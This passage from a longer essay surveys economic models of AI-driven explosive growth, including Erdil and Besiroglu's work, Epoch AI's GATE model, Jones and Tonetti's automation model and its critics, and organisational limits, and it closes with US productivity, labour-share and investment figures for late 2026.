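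The best candidate for a difference in kind is what *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Acceleration from steam engines required more miners and more customers, and acceleration from better computers required chip companies to keep hiring engineers. An AI that did all the research on its own software might sustain acceleration without such growth.

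However, human population growth may have passed a similar test. In Kremer's model, more people produced more ideas, and those ideas let a fixed amount of land support more people, with no outside help. AI would restore that loop by different means. Population growth also had broad effects, because people can work on any problem.

The clearest difference from population growth is speed. A new person takes about twenty years to become a researcher, while a new AI model takes about three months to train, so AI could go through eighty rounds of improvement in the time people need for one. It is still unknown whether AI can keep improving itself without more people or chips, and reports of faster research can't settle the question while AI companies are adding more of each. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that the strength of self-improvement is hard to estimate because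 it depends on many inputs and possible bottlenecks.

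## AI in the wider economy

Even if AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly, the rest of the economy might still grow at its old pace, as it did while computing became vastly cheaper. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, with writers who think the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year.

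### Workers that output can buy

The main economic reason to treat AI as special is that an economy could use its output to build more workers. A standard production function shows why this matters:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here Y is output, A is technology, L is labour and K is capital (machines and buildings). The two exponents add to 1, so doubling both labour and capital doubles output. At present, people can turn output into more capital but not into more labour, because higher incomes no longer lead to larger families. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, so saving and investing can't sustain growth without better technology.

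If machines can do every job a person can, labor (L) includes machine workers as well as people, and investors can increase both L and capital (K). Doubling both doubles output, which pays for twice as much investment, so the economy can grow exponentially even if technology never improves.

If some of the extra output pays for research, growth accelerates. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate by Bloom and his colleagues that each doubling of research effort eventually raises technology by about 0.32 doublings. Doubling all labour, capital and research then raises output by 1.32 doublings, or 2.5-fold. Any figure above one doubling makes growth hyperbolic. The feedback loop is the same as in Kremer's population model, except that extra output leads to more machines instead of more children.

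The loop needs machines that can do physical work as well as think. If half of all labour is mental and half is physical, and AI can do only the mental half, the inputs that investors can increase have exponents of 0.3 and 0.35, which add up to 0.65. With the 0.32 from technology included, doubling these inputs raises output by 0.97 doublings, just too little for growth to keep accelerating. Robots that could do the physical half would bring the total back to 1.32. The even split is only an illustration, but it shows that an economy with excellent software could still be short of physical labour.

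*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that models treating AI as a perfect substitute for labour need an elasticity of substitution far above existing estimates. Those estimates are based on machines that could do only parts of people's jobs, so they are weak evidence about a machine that could do whole jobs. But they are a good reason not to assume that the next generation of AI will be able to do whole jobs.

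### The price of a machine worker

Erdil and Besiroglu also worked out how cheap machine workers would have to be for growth to become explosive without any new technology. If people invest a share s of output and each machine worker costs c dollars to build, their result implies that the economy grows each year by about

30% × s × (150,000/c)^0.7

By one estimate, the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, and the computer hardware and electricity to match it would have cost roughly $15,000 at 2023 prices. If people invest 20% of output, the formula gives growth of 30% a year. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations, a machine worker costs $150,000 and growth is only 6%. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

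The estimate leaves out the cost of robots. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding at about $100,000. If every machine worker needed one, the total cost per worker would be $115,000 and growth would be about 7%. That figure is probably too low, because many jobs need no robot and robots would get cheaper if factories made them by the million, but the cost of robots could still matter more than the cost of AI.

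An economy can also grow without making people richer. If population and output both double, the average person is no better off. Machine workers don't need food or housing, so people would have to consume all the extra output, and they might not want ten times as much of the same things. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept this objection, but they argue that most people could consume far more without any new inventions by living as the richest people in their country already do.

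Growth could also become explosive for a while if machines quickly took over most tasks. Suppose they can do 90% of tasks in unlimited amounts, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The weak-link calculation for free software would then give a tenfold rise in output. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that all the people and equipment move from the automated tasks to the remaining 10%, which raises output another tenfold, or 100-fold in total. The economy would grow by 58% a year if this took ten years, and by about 10% a year if it took fifty.

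At an elasticity of 0.2, which makes weak links much more restrictive, output would rise about 18-fold, or 33% a year if the rise took ten years and 6% a year if it took fifty. The speed of automation therefore matters at least as much as the elasticity that economists usually argue about. Assuming unlimited machine labor is also generous, since Erdil and Besiroglu themselves estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million machine workers, compared with more than three billion human ones.

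Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution, but smugglers took out machines, plans and people anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Nuclear power is a counterexample, since safety rules contributed to its high cost. Erdil and Besiroglu expect governments to treat AI more like nuclear weapons, which countries have sought despite efforts to stop them, because AI could bring so much money and military power. Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

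### Explosive growth without an intelligence explosion

By 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu had become more confident about growth, though not about superintelligence. Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* describes them as expecting full automation only after 2045 and considering an intelligence explosion implausible. They still expect the economy to double every year once full automation arrives. They and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In its announcement, quoted in Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*, the company bets that most of AI's value will come from ordinary labour rather than from "geniuses in a data center". They now have a commercial interest in this view, but it follows from their earlier argument, which depends mainly on the number of workers.

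Erdil had also started a larger model of AI and growth, called GATE, at the research group Epoch AI, and Besiroglu coordinated the project. In its standard simulations, growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do 50% to 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, were surprised that such fast growth took so little automation. They added uncertain investors, workers who can't change jobs and AI developers who capture only part of the value they create. Growth still reached 12% a year by the time AI could do 40% of tasks.

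GATE's forecasts for the near future are much too high. The standard version forecasts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for the Stargate data centres. The model leaves out robotics and the time businesses take to adopt new technology. Both could slow growth a great deal, so the fact that growth accelerates easily in GATE is only modest evidence that it would do so in reality.

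### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much growth automation has produced before asking what AI might add. A firm usually replaces workers with a machine at the point where the two cost the same, so it saves almost nothing on the day it switches. It gains afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while people get better at the task slowly or not at all. Growth in total factor productivity is then

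baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

By one estimate, machines in American private business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs between 1950 and 2023. Capital's share averaged 35%, so automation contributed about 1.3 points a year to productivity growth. Everything else together contributed roughly −0.1 points, leaving actual growth of 1.2% a year. On these figures, automation produced nearly all the productivity growth.

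The weak point is the record of which tasks machines had taken over. ChatGPT estimated that the automated share of tasks rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with about 2% of the remaining tasks automated each year. If the true rate was half that, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the main finding largely disappears. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to check it.

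### Two futures from one model

One model of the future economy contains a feedback loop. Output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which then take over more of the work in both production and research. Weak links in this process slow it down.

Jones presented updated results in May 2026 for two scenarios. In the first, machines continue to improve as they have across American business. In the second, "Moore's law everywhere", machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

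| Result for 2040 | Continuing the past | Moore's law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that year | 2.3% | 13% |
| Income per person compared with steady 2% growth | 4% higher | 3.2 times as high |

In the first scenario, income in 2060 is only 15% higher than it would be with steady growth. In the second, it is more than 20 times as high by 2050. The gap comes almost entirely from how quickly machines improve outside the computer industry.

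Long-run growth depends on whether people always have to do some essential tasks. Growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, but if people permanently keep 3% of the tasks, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slower scenario, the two futures look almost the same for about 75 years, so we can't tell from today's growth figures which one we are heading for.

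The elasticity between tasks and the projected income gains have changed between drafts. The slides for a January 2026 talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), use an elasticity of 0.5 and put 2060 income 19% above trend. A March draft uses 0.3 and gets 13%, and the newest version uses 0.2. These changes hardly affect the next few decades, but they matter a lot later on. Growth in the main scenario exploded in the January version but settled at about 19% a year in the March draft.

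The reason is that the model sits close to a threshold. If Φ is the strength of the whole feedback loop and n is population growth, the economy's long-run growth rate is

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

as long as Φ is below 1. Above 1, growth explodes. The January figure for Φ was 1.40 and the March figure was 0.95. With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives growth of 19%, while 0.90 gives only 9%. Ord's warning about estimates of r near 1 applies here too, since nobody can measure such a quantity to within 0.05.

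Jones expects AI to bring much more change between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but he argues that an explosion in growth could unfold slowly. His example is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after driverless cars completed a desert race in 2005.

### Critics of the slow explosion

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) responded to an early draft by saying that nothing in the model is specific to AI. New ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but in practice the tasks that hold everything else back become the most valuable to automate, so companies should aim their research at them. The model also treats a better AI training method like any other idea, so it can't represent AI that mainly improves AI. Coey suggests adding digital workers as a separate input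 that grows with investment, the mechanism Erdil and Besiroglu rely on.

The point about aiming research is good, but a strong incentive doesn't guarantee success. Builders and care homes have faced high labour costs for decades but have automated little of their work. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building a model with them.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts more of the model but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario. He thinks robots will do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. He expects weak links to remain after that, but mostly in things like energy. In his view, the elasticity that limits growth in the model would stop mattering once human labour was no longer the scarce input. He adds that the data on past automation end between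 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects of general-purpose AI.

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night or rewiring a renovated building. McCluskey expects machines to be better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth requires. His evidence comes largely from tests of computer work, such as METR's, and he assumes physical tasks will follow the same pattern. Self-driving cars are evidence against this, since they took far longer to become reliable than early demonstrations implied. But if he is right about robots, his growth forecast is reasonable, and he thinks the Jones and Tonetti model would produce it too.

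### Organisations as the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the economy would change so quickly even if the machines worked. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and getting people and organisations to adopt them as separate stages, each with its own pace. They note that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital, for instance, has to test a diagnostic program on its own patients, because a program that did well in the developer's tests may miss many cases on the ward.

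This limit differs from the one in Jones and Tonetti's model, where growth is slow because machines can't yet do certain tasks cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor are also concerned with tasks that machines can already do, but where organisations have not rearranged their work to use them. American factories had the same problem with electric motors.

With Rishi Bommasani, they restated the argument in November 2026, after another year of rapid AI progress. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, and open-ended ones. Much of the work in an ordinary company is open-ended. A manager may not learn for years whether a new product or a new hire was a good choice, and better AI can't shorten that wait much.

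There is some direct evidence that organisation matters. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) find that investment in AI raises firms' productivity, and they trace the gains to firm-specific know-how that staff build up by doing the work. A competitor can buy the same AI model but not that experience. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, any lasting effect of language models will probably take years to appear in the economic data.

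However, AI might adapt to organisations more easily than earlier machines did. Unlike an electric motor, which could not help redesign a factory, an AI system can suggest how to reorganise an office and write the software to do it. New firms could also start with AI and have no old routines to replace. These advantages could shorten the delay considerably, but they would not remove it, because customers have to learn to trust the new firms and somebody still has to take legal responsibility when a machine makes a mistake.

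### The American economy in late 2026

The latest figures show American output growing at an annual rate of 4.3% between July and September, or about 1.1% over the three months, according to the government's revised estimate (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). That is fast for a rich country, but growth also passed 4% in the third quarter of 2023, when AI was a much smaller part of the economy.

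If machines were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour worked should be rising unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reported that it rose 2.1% from a year earlier. That is close to the average since the late 1940s and at the low end of the range for the past two years. This resembles the scenario in which AI continues past trends more than the one in which Moore's law applies everywhere. However, a single year is weak evidence, and a delay like the one before electric motors raised productivity would produce the same figure.

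Workers' share of income looks more like what a growth explosion would require. Wages and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from producing goods and services (*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, International Business Times, 2026). The full-year share for 2026 is on course to fall below half for the first time since records began in 1929. If machines replaced workers, income would shift in this way from wages to the owners of the machines, and a rising capital share was one of the signs that Nordhaus looked for.

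The share of income going to workers has drifted down for decades from about 58% around 1970, and most of the fall happened before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Higher profits and rents can reduce the share without any automation. With productivity growing at an ordinary rate, the low share doesn't yet show that AI is doing the work people used to do.

### Investment before productivity

Output can grow quickly even when productivity doesn't, because statisticians count a data centre as output when it is built, long before anyone knows whether it is useful. Axios attributed the upward revision in growth partly to business investment in AI and partly to consumer spending.

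Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and are forecast to spend roughly twice as much in 2026. The extra $380 billion would equal about 1.2% of American output. It would add less than that to growth, because the firms build some data centres abroad and buy many of their chips from Taiwan, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate output. If half the extra money went abroad, the rest would add about 0.6 percentage points to growth that year.

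This boost lasts only while spending keeps rising. If the firms spent the same amount again in 2027, investment would add nothing to growth, and if they spent less, it would reduce growth. Productivity, by contrast, is output per hour of work. Building a data centre adds to output, but it also adds to the hours that electricians and builders work. Productivity across the economy rises substantially only once other firms use the computing power to do their own work better.

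Firms also have to spend time on changes that don't appear in the statistics as output. An insurance company might have staff spend a year redesigning its claims process around AI. The statistics count their hours but not the new procedures they create, so the company looks less productive until those procedures start to raise output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), named for the way measured productivity dips before it rises.

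Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes a model in which investors put large amounts of money into chip factories and data centres while AI still produces little, because they expect enormous returns from automation later. The present boom fits that description, but it would look the same if investors were overestimating the returns, as those who paid for too much fibre-optic cable did in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter warn that today's technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending.
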